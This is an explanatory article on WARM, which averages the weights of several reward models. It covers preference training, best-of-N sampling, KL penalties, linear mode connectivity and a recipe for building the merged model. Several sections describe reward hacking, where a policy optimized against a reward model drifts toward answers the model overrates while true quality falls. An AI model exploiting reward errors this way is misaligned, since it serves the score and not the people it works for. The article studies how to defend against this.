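# Weight-averaged reward models: merging several reward models into one

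## Reward models, overoptimization and two ways to combine models

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score that estimates how a human reader would judge the answer. Developers use the score to train a second language model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's answers. Tens of thousands of human judgments can then guide training on far more answers than people could read. But the estimate is sometimes wrong, and a policy heavily optimized to raise the score drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

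Separately trained reward models make partly different mistakes, which suggests combining them. The established way is to run every model on each answer and average the scores. In *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed instead averaging the models' weights, which are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The result is one reward model of ordinary size, also called a reward model soup.

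### Training on pairs of answers

Reward model training usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a pretrained language model further trained on example answers. Developers replace its last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Each training example is a comparison in which a labeler reads two answers to a prompt x and picks the better one. The preferred answer is labeled y⁺ and the other y⁻. The labeler may be a person or another language model. For WARM, Ramé and colleagues had a large model from Google's PaLM family choose between summaries.

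Such labels contain no scores, so training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability of winning. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

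Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of the same post at 1.4 and 0.6. The model then predicts that a labeler will prefer the first with probability σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeler did pick the first, the loss is 0.37, and the gradient pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.31 (one minus the predicted probability). If the labeler picked the second, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.69. The gradient here is more than twice as strong when the label contradicts the model as when it agrees. This is desirable when the label is right, but it also drives the model to fit labeling mistakes.

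The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and developers fix the zero point afterwards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Their labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, so the team kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch.

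The standard check on a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5 percent of the time. The labelers matched one another 66.9 percent of the time, so the model had little room to improve on this measure.

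### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N means more selection pressure, and it moves the answers further from what the SFT model would ordinarily write. The KL divergence measures that distance. It is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-N the usual formula, in natural logarithms, is

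KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives about 1.20 for N = 8 and about 5.91 for N = 1000, the two sample sizes in the WARM experiments. The formula follows from ranks. Let u be the fraction of the SFT model's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u under that density, and the average of log u there is −1/N.

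This derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best-of-N policy can at most give the better answer every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. They also showed that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. At N = 1000, that bound guarantees accuracy only if δ is far below one in two million. Long free-form text can meet this condition but one-word answers cannot, so readers of best-of-N plots should check which kind of task produced them.

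Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training loop samples answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers likelier. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from each score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times likelier than the SFT model to write some answer and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30 points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

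The KL penalty is popular, but how much it helps is uncertain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied its strength and found that true quality depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warned that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. A KL divergence of 6 is large for best-of-N but very small for reinforcement learning, so the measure is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing the two methods.

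### The overoptimization curve

As a policy is optimized against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality rises only for a while, flattens, and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained summarization policies under penalties of different strengths and had labelers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, quality dropped until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

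Human judgments are too expensive for mapping such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the truth and called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Optimizing against a small model while watching the gold score gave curves with a simple shape. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N was

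R(d) = d(a − b·d)

and under reinforcement learning it was d(a − b·log d), with a and b fitted to each reward model and each method. They chose the best-of-N form on data up to N = 1000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and more than a curve drawn through known points.

In the best-of-N form, the gold score reaches its peak of a²/(4b) at d = a/(2b), which is the point to stop optimizing. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or N of roughly 1,400, and by a KL divergence of 25 the whole gain is gone. The coefficient b captures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Halving b without changing a doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. A comparison at one fixed KL divergence can miss the peak of either model, which is why claims about better reward models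 are presented as curves.

Ramé and colleagues used a similar arrangement. As a stand-in for true quality, they used a control reward from a separate PaLM reward model, which was larger than the ones under test and pretrained differently. In their reinforcement learning runs, the control reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT model. A control reward also comes from a model, which makes some of the same errors as the models it is used to evaluate.

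More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 99.0 percent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 percent for a straight line. The data grew 500-fold, while the square root of the logarithm grew by about 40 percent. If that holds for human labels, which Aouad and colleagues did not test, buying more comparisons is an expensive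 way to counter overoptimization, and methods that get more from the same comparisons deserve attention.

### Two causes

Ramé and colleagues trace the problem to two sources. One is distribution shift. Labelers judge a fixed set of answers, often from other models, and the policy's own answers differ more from that set as training proceeds. A reward model that relied on a convenient feature of the training data, such as length, may badly misjudge answers where that feature no longer tracks quality. Its scores can also become more extreme on unfamiliar answers, which pushes the policy further toward them.

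The other source is inconsistent labels. Labelers get tired, misread, rely on shortcuts such as politeness or bullet points, or want different things. Ramé and colleagues cite the 72.6 percent agreement between InstructGPT's labelers as evidence and call it low. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which reported the figure, calls this agreement "quite high" for such a complex task and reports 77.3 percent for a second group of labelers. Both descriptions are fair. If every pair had one right answer and labelers erred independently at the same rate, 72.6 percent agreement would imply that about 16 percent of the labels are wrong. But some of the disagreement must come from real differences in taste, which more careful labeling would not remove.

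The two causes shape the curve differently. Gao and colleagues considered the case where the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then raises true quality by V/(V + W) points on average, where V is the variance of quality and W is the variance of the noise. If W is half of V, that is two thirds of a point. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Real curves do fall, so simple noise can't be the only cause. Errors that grow as answers become less like the training data are an obvious candidate.

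### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Suppose a developer has trained M reward models, the members, with weights φ₁ to φ_M. A prediction ensemble keeps all of them and averages their scores:

score = [r₁(x, y) + … + r_M(x, y)] / M

A weight average adds up the members' weights, parameter by parameter, divides by M, and scores the answer once with the resulting model:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M, score = r_φ(x, y)

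An ensemble of M reward models averages their scores, which divides the noise variance by M if their errors are independent and equally large. In the example above, with five members, each point of score would correspond to 0.91 points of quality instead of 0.67. The real gain is smaller because members that train on the same data have correlated errors. An ensemble also requires M models in memory and M scoring passes for every answer.

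The weight average needs only one of each, but it is much less obvious that it should work. For example, a toy reward model might have two weights, v and w, and score an input z as v·w·z. If one member has v = w = 1 and another has v = w = −1, both return z, and so does their ensemble. Their weight average has v = w = 0 and returns zero for every input. Large networks have many such equivalent arrangements of weights, and averaging across them destroys what each member learned. The method therefore depends on members that start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough together that the models on the straight line between them also work well, a property called linear mode connectivity.

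A reward model soup merges reward models before any policy trains against them, whereas two methods with similar names merge policies. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes one copy of a model on each of several different rewards, then interpolates between the copies' weights to trade one goal off against another. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) takes the reward model as given. It uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference point for the KL penalty, merges several separately trained policies, and then moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its starting point. A developer could use WARM and WARP together by training policies against a weight-averaged reward model and then merging those policies with WARP.

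## When the weights of separately trained models can be averaged

Averaging weights only makes sense if each parameter plays the same role in every member, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output, where each hidden unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. The network computes

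ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

because at most one of the two terms is nonzero for any x. Now swap the units. The new network has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and it also computes x. But the mean of the two networks has a zero in all four positions, so it returns 0 for every input. A prediction ensemble of the same two networks returns x.

The output degrades gradually as the weights move from one network toward the midpoint between the two. At a fraction λ of the way to the other network, the weights in both layers are multiplied by 1 − 2λ, so the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. A quarter of the way along, the network returns x/4 instead of x.

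A hidden layer with n units has n! such orderings, or more than 3.6 million for ten units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also allow other changes to the weights that leave the output the same. For instance, an attention layer multiplies pairs of weight matrices together, so a change to one matrix can cancel a change to the other. The toy reward model v·w·z from the previous section has the same property. Members with weights (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) both return z, but their average, (2.5, 0.625), returns about 1.56z. In a large network, these distortions would differ from unit to unit and scramble the output. Nothing makes two networks trained separately from random weights arrive at matching arrangements.

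### What a shared start changes

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two models must share before their weights can be averaged. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end on the same data in a different random order. They then measured the error of 30 networks spaced along the line between the two copies' final weights.

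With k = 0, the copies began from identical random weights, yet the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small handwritten-digit classifier. The rise shrank as k increased, and disappeared once k reached 3 percent of training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split. The outcome was the same, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split.

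Fine-tuning splits the runs much later, after all of pretraining, but it also changes the task. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this case with image classifiers pretrained on ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned to classify chest X-rays, clip art or sketches. They found no drop in performance along the straight line between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Performance dropped clearly between two models trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. They describe the fine-tuned models as sharing a basin, a region of weight space where the loss is low, including on the straight line between any two of its points.

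The weights of two fine-tuned models also tended to be closer together than those of two models trained from scratch. On clip art, the distances were 178 and 822. On chest X-rays, the distances differed less, at 200 and 255, but the early internal features of the fine-tuned models were far more alike. They scored 0.82 on a similarity index where 1 means identical, compared with 0.009 for the models trained from scratch. A short distance between two sets of weights is therefore weak evidence that they can be averaged.

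In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a method, which WARM applies to reward models. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, 72 times with randomly chosen training settings. The best single model reached 80.38 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97 percent, while averaging five selected on held-out data gave 81.03 percent. On five test sets with different kinds of images, both averages beat the best single model by about three points. For some pairs of models, weights between the two performed poorly, mainly when a run had used a high learning rate, which is why averaging all 72 was not the best choice on ImageNet.

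The gains on text were much smaller. With BERT, an early language model, the selected average matched the best single model on two classification tasks and beat it by 0.5 and 0.7 points on two others. A reward model is closer to these text classifiers than to CLIP, so the image results suggest larger gains than a developer should expect.

### Accuracy along the line

Ramé and colleagues state linear mode connectivity in terms of pairwise accuracy. For members φ₁ and φ₂ with the same pretraining, and for every λ between 0 and 1,

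Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

The condition requires a model partway between two members to have a ranking accuracy at least equal to the average of the members' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. If the members score 76 and 70 percent, the model at the midpoint must score at least 73 percent, but it doesn't have to beat the better member. Ramé and colleagues present the condition as an empirical observation, and the pairs of reward models they tested met it by less than one percentage point.

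Most research on the subject uses a loss barrier instead:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) − ½[L(φ₁) + L(φ₂)]

where L is the loss. Researchers call two models linearly connected when this barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues used the error rate in place of the loss and allowed a rise of up to two percentage points.

The two definitions can give different results. The barrier compares the worst point on the line with the mean of the endpoints, which suits endpoints of equal quality. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 76 to 70 percent, the error version of the formula gives a barrier of three points, although no model on the line is worse than the weaker endpoint. WARM's condition compares each point with the matching weighted average of the endpoints, so this line satisfies it, as it should. Some researchers also define the barrier using this weighted average.

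Accuracy, however, does not depend on the size of the scores. In the network with swapped units, every point on the line except the midpoint still ranks all inputs correctly, because (1 − 2λ)² is positive. The Bradley-Terry loss rises as the scores shrink. For two answers whose true scores differ by 2, it is 0.13 at either end, 0.47 a quarter of the way along and 0.69 at the midpoint, where the model scores both answers the same. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of this change. The scale matters in reinforcement learning because the same KL penalty has more influence relative to the reward when the reward model's scores have shrunk.

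Ramé and colleagues count a pair as correct when the preferred answer scores at least as high as the other. By this definition, a reward model that returns zero for everything has an accuracy of 100 percent. Exact ties are rare in a large model with real-valued scores, but counting each as half correct avoids the problem.

The condition covers only two models at a time, and meeting it for every pair doesn't guarantee a good average of three or more. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, plotted the loss over triangles with a fine-tuned model at each corner. The loss rose slightly in the middle of the triangle even when the three models were of the same kind and connected well in pairs. A developer will use the model at the center, so that model needs its own test.

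### How far the average agrees with the ensemble

A Taylor expansion shows what a weight average has in common with an ensemble. Take one prompt and answer, and write r(φ) for the score as a function of the weights. Let c be the midpoint between two members, so that the members are c + d and c − d. With g for the gradient of the score at c and H for its matrix of second derivatives,

r(c + d) = r(c) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd + …

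r(c − d) = r(c) − gᵀd + ½dᵀHd − …

The ensemble returns the mean of these two lines. The gradient terms cancel, and so do all other terms of odd order:

½[r(c + d) + r(c − d)] = r(c) + ½dᵀHd + terms of order 4, 6 and so on

The weight average returns r(c), so the two methods agree to first order. The leading difference is ½dᵀHd, which measures how sharply the score curves along the line between the members. Halving the distance between them cuts this term to a quarter.

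The toy model v·w·z has no higher-order terms, so the curvature term accounts exactly for the difference between the ensemble's output and the averaged model's, whether that difference is small or large. Members with weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) each return 0.99z, and so does their ensemble. Their average, (1, 1), returns z, so the curvature term is −0.01z. The previous section's members, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each return z, but their average, (0, 0), returns 0, so the curvature term is the ensemble's entire output.

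With more than two members, the deviations from the average still sum to zero, so the gradient terms still cancel, but the third-order terms generally don't. The leading difference becomes the mean of ½dᵢᵀHdᵢ over the members, where dᵢ is the deviation of member i. If this term is the same for two answers to a prompt, it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

Ramé and colleagues justify the agreement by assuming that the distance between members is much smaller than 1. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a performance guarantee that tightens as the distance shrinks, and uses this to explain why a shared pretrained model helps. Real distances can be much larger than 1. Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, report distances of about 200. The expansion can still hold at such distances if the score is nearly linear in the direction of d. Fine-tuning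 from a good starting point seems to produce such directions, but this is an empirical regularity that no theorem guarantees.

The expansion doesn't determine which method is better, because dᵀHd can have either sign. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss. For an equal average of two reward models, and without a factor that they fitted to rescale the predictions, it becomes

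L_average − L_ensemble ≈ ⅛·(−L″ + E[p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)²])

L″ is the second derivative of the loss along the line, at the weight average. m₁ and m₂ are the margins by which the two members score the preferred answer above the other, and p is the probability that the weight average gives to the preferred answer. E is the mean over pairs of answers. If the loss curves upward on both sides of the weight average, L″ is positive, which favors the weight average. The other term always favors the ensemble, but it is small when the members agree or when the weight average is confident.

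Image classifiers are often confident, which helps explain why soups do well on them. Reward models often aren't, because human labelers often disagree. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.01 at p = 0.99 but 0.21 at p = 0.7. If the members' margins typically differ by 1, the second term then adds about 0.026 to the average's loss relative to the ensemble's. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, and the curvature of the loss valley can outweigh it. Wortsman and colleagues found that the approximation closely tracked measured differences once they excluded the runs with the highest learning rate.

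For language models, *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports related evidence on value models, which estimate the reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. A language model guided by interpolated value models earned rewards at least as high as the weighted sum of those it earned with each value model alone. Like WARM, the paper treats merging as an approximation to averaging predictions.

### Members that are too far apart

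Two reward models built on different pretrained models, like two networks trained from scratch, can't be averaged directly. If their layers differ in size, the average isn't defined, and even if the sizes match, a unit in one model doesn't correspond to the unit in the same position in the other. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such models need neuron alignment before merging, and tests only models that share a base.

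Alignment means reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then averaging the weights. This would fully repair the two-unit example. *BUMP* (2026) cites earlier work by Ainsworth and colleagues that reached a barrier of zero this way. Large transformers require more than reordering, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a procedure that also learns the continuous transformations relating one model's weights to the other's. These are research methods with settings to tune. A developer who controls the training of all members can avoid the problem by starting every run from the same model.

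Averaging models that share a starting point can still fail if training moves them too far. In the CLIP experiments, the average and the ensemble performed alike at low learning rates, but both gained little because the models barely differed. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates, the ensemble outperformed the average, and both were worse than at moderate rates.

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, found that one quantity accounts for much of this pattern:

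noise scale = η / [B(1 − μ)]

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and μ the momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next. Doubling the learning rate and halving the batch size have the same effect on it. As the noise scale grew, the benefit of merging rose to a peak and then fell, until merging failed altogether. On one image task, a learning rate of 0.2 gave a median gain of 1.2 points and a rate of 0.01 gave 0.2 points, although the individual models were about equally accurate. Most of their networks were small image classifiers trained from scratch, so the best noise scale for a reward model will be different. The result does suggest that an average with no gain can come from members that are too similar as well as from members that are too far apart.

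Longer training has a similar effect. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) examined language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The loss barrier between models grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training length. The paper concludes that LoRA keeps models inside the basin of the pretrained model. The 0.35 figure doesn't carry over to reward models because their loss has a different scale. A barrier of 0.35 in Bradley-Terry loss would be half the loss of a model that guesses at random.

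LoRA also has a minor version of the toy model's problem. Its correction to each weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, and the average of two products differs from the product of the averages. The true weight average therefore comes from averaging the full corrections, not the smaller matrices separately.

### Separate basins from one pretrained model

The most worrying counterexample for reward models involves fine-tuning with ordinary settings. Juneja and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data, and they differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the new output layer.

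The copies fell into two clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of models in the same cluster but rose between models in different clusters. On ordinary test data the clusters had nearly equal accuracy, 84.4 percent for the larger one and 83.9 percent for the smaller one, which held 12 models. They differed much more on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Both clusters did poorly on such pairs. The larger one was right 30.1 percent of the time, and the smaller one, which relied on the shortcut almost completely, was right 9.6 percent of the time.

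To find the clusters, Juneja and colleagues refined the usual barrier measure. Along the line between two models, the loss can fall, rise and fall again without exceeding its value at the ends, and a barrier measured only from end to end misses that rise. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any segment of the line, and it separated the clusters more clearly than the ordinary barrier did.

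Reordering units doesn't explain the clusters. Juneja and colleagues found no reordering that improved the match when they applied an alignment method within each attention head. More training didn't merge the clusters either. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster, while those deep inside a cluster moved closer to its center. On a grammar task, 47 of 48 models formed one cluster, but the single outlier did best on unfamiliar sentences, so the minority isn't always the worse group.

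Like the models in this experiment, reward models have a new output layer and are trained on labels that a shortcut such as answer length can partly predict. If some members relied on length and others on content, their average could land on a barrier even if every member had passed the same accuracy test. Testing points along the line between members on ordinary held-out pairs should reveal the barrier.

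Two findings suggest that averaging may be less trouble in practice. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its copies were of similar size. Juneja and colleagues also tried linear probing, which trains the new output layer alone before the rest of the network is unfrozen. All runs then start from nearly the same point, and the barriers were much smaller. WARM uses linear probing partly for this reason, but it also makes the models more alike, which reduces the possible gain from averaging them.

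### Limits of a shared base model

Work on larger language models confirms that sharing a base model isn't enough for merging to work. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that merging models fine-tuned from one base can fail catastrophically for certain combinations of tasks, even when each model performs well alone. It attributes the failures to incompatible internal representations and proves a bound on the distortion from merging that grows with the square of the representations' spread. Members of a weight-averaged reward model normally learn the same task from the same comparisons, so they should be far less prone to this failure than, say, a coding model merged with a translation model. The risk is higher when members learn from different preference datasets.

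*Will it Merge?* (2026) grouped fine-tuned updates by how well they survived merging and found that the base model's prior knowledge was a key predictor. One plausible reason is that a model that can already do most of a task needs only a small update to learn the rest. This would favor training reward models from a base model that can already judge answers reasonably well, although the paper did not test reward models.

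Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, applied WARM's inequality to a reward model for generated images. They interpolated between a pretrained vision-language model and the reward model fine-tuned from it, rather than between two members. The inequality held on human preferences, where intermediate models scored above the straight line between the two endpoints, though none beat the fully fine-tuned model. It failed on tests of visual understanding, such as counting objects or telling left from right. Intermediate models scored below the line on these tests, and those closest to the pretrained model did especially badly.

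Whether two models are connected thus depends on the dataset as well as the models. An image reward model needs to count objects to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, but this ability had suffered even though preference accuracy was good along the whole line between the two models. Pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons can't show the loss of an ability that those comparisons rarely require.

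## How to train, select and average the reward models

Careful training makes a good average likely but doesn't guarantee it, so steps 5 and 6 below check the result. Steps 1 to 4 follow the main experiments of Ramé and colleagues, who trained ten reward models and averaged the best of them. They also ran sweeps like the one in step 5 to show that pairs of reward models were connected, but they didn't use the sweeps to reject models, and they didn't measure the scale of the merged reward.

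```
# 1. Common start
run supervised fine-tuning once, saving checkpoints at 8k, 10k and 12k steps
head = output layer trained on the comparisons, all other weights frozen

# 2. Different members
for i = 1 to 10:
    body = one of the three checkpoints
    rate = one of {1e-5, 4e-5, 1e-4}
    drop = one of {0.05, 0.1}
    member[i] = train(body + head, comparisons shuffled with seed i, rate, drop)

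# 3. Rank
sort members by accuracy on the selection set, best first

# 4. Average
merged = (member[1] + ... + member[M]) / M

# 5. Sweep
for each pair (a, b) among the M members:
    for t = 0, 0.1, ..., 1:
        measure accuracy and loss of (1 - t)*a + t*b
    if accuracy dips below the straight line from a to b:
        drop the member responsible and return to step 4

# 6. Rescale
s = spread of merged scores / mean spread of the members' scores
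KL coefficient = s * (coefficient tuned for a single reward model)
```

The sum in step 4 should use 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit formats common in training keep only two or three significant digits, and fine-tuning can change a weight by too little to show up in those digits.

### One starting point for every member

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-XXS, a small language model, for 12,000 steps on the preferred summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a new output layer by linear probing and gave a copy of it to each reward model to be averaged.

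A simplified calculation shows why the copies should match. The last step of a reward model multiplies a vector of features f by the output layer's weights w. Suppose two members have layers w₁ and w₂ and features f₁ and f₂, and that averaging their weights also averages their features. The merged score is then

¼(w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₁·f₂ + w₂·f₁)

whereas a prediction ensemble returns ½(w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂). If the two layers began as copies and moved only a little, the mixed terms w₁·f₂ and w₂·f₁ are about as large as the other two, and the results agree. If the layers began as unrelated random values and each network adapted its features to its own layer, the mixed terms contribute almost nothing, and the merged score is half the size of the ensemble's. With M members it falls to 1/M.

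That is the extreme case, and the damage in practice should be smaller because pretraining supplies most of the features regardless of the output layer. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained five reward models with different random seeds, starting from the pretrained Gemma2-2B without supervised fine-tuning. Averaging them still reduced overoptimization. Linear probing is still worth doing because it trains only one layer and so takes little compute.

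### Making the members differ

Averaging the scores of two reward models can improve accuracy only on pairs where the models disagree, because when both score the same answer higher, so does their average. If two equally accurate models disagree on 4 percent of held-out pairs, each is right on half of those. An ensemble that averages their scores can therefore gain at most 2 percentage points over either model, and only by getting every disputed pair right. A weight average that behaves like the ensemble has roughly the same limit. A developer can measure the disagreement in a few minutes before merging, and if it is below 1 percent, there is almost nothing to gain.

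Greater differences between members raise this limit, but they also make the weight average a worse approximation of the ensemble, and eventually the members no longer connect. Ramé and colleagues tried to stay between these extremes by varying four things within a mild range:

- the order of the training data
- the learning rate, at 1e-5, 4e-5 or 1e-4
- dropout, the share of activations that training randomly switches off at each step, at 0.05 or 0.1
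- the SFT checkpoint from which the member starts, after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps

The last three allow 18 combinations, enough for ten members without repeats. The learning rates shouldn't be copied to another setup, because they were used with the Adafactor optimizer, which can scale each update to the size of the weights it changes. The same rate may produce a much larger or smaller step with a different optimizer. A safer approach is to find the best learning rate for a single reward model and spread the members around it. Fu and colleagues normally trained reward models at 5e-6, and their five members used 3e-6, 4e-6, 5e-6, 6e-6 and 7e-6.

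Ramé and colleagues call the use of several SFT checkpoints Baklava, after the diamond shape of the diagram, in which paths fan out from one fine-tuning run and meet again at the average. Earlier soups started every member from identical weights, but Baklava requires only that the members share their pretraining. It needs no extra data or training, because the supervised run passes through these checkpoints anyway. An older method, model ratatouille, gets different starting points by first fine-tuning on several auxiliary tasks, which requires more of both. Ramé and colleagues warn that using a checkpoint from too early in the supervised run would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy. The earliest one they used was two thirds of the way through.

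Averaging checkpoints from a single training run takes less compute than training several reward models. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000 of one run and gained less than they did from separate runs. The two checkpoints share their first 8,000 steps, with the same data order and settings, so they make mostly the same mistakes. Using an earlier checkpoint would add variety, but it would be a less accurate reward model. They found no good compromise between variety and accuracy, and used only the last checkpoint of each run.

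### How many members to keep

After training, Ramé and colleagues ranked the ten members by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries the members had not seen. Several policies had written these summaries, some only pretrained and others further trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The set was out-of-distribution, meaning that its summaries differed systematically from the training summaries, which came from another family of models. Ranking on such a set is sensible because accuracy on data that resembles the training set can be a poor guide to accuracy on a policy's output.

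They then averaged the top M members for each M from 1 to 10 and compared this with adding members in other orders: two random orders, the best member followed by the rest at random, and worst to best. They concluded that adding members from best to worst is a reliable heuristic. All the accuracies lay between roughly 75 and 77 percent, so the order changes accuracy by a point or so at most. Only the results for M from 2 to 9 are informative about averaging, because the best-first order must win at M = 1, where the same data defined the ranking, and every order gives the same model at M = 10.

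Averaging more reward models did not always help. In reinforcement learning, averaging all ten instead of six delayed overoptimization but did not improve the best policy. The four extra models were individually less accurate, which Ramé and colleagues suspect is the reason.

Diminishing returns are another possible reason. If the members' errors have equal variance W and correlation ρ, the error variance of their mean is

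W·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls from W for one member to 0.58W for six, but only to 0.55W for ten. Even equally good extra members would have changed little, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the comparison with ten members of similar accuracy would separate them. Until then, a developer should expect most of the benefit from the first five or six members.

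### Ranking on the test set

Ramé and colleagues ranked the members and reported accuracy on the same 92,000 comparisons. This normally inflates the result, because the top-ranked model is partly the luckiest one, but with so much data the effect is small. If ten members were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 5 percent of pairs, the top-ranked member's measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by about 0.08 percentage points. On a set of 2,000 pairs, which is closer to what many developers have, the excess would be about 0.54 points, as large as the gains from averaging in these experiments. Selecting this way also inflates the accuracy of the best single member more than that of the averaged model, so it doesn't favor WARM.

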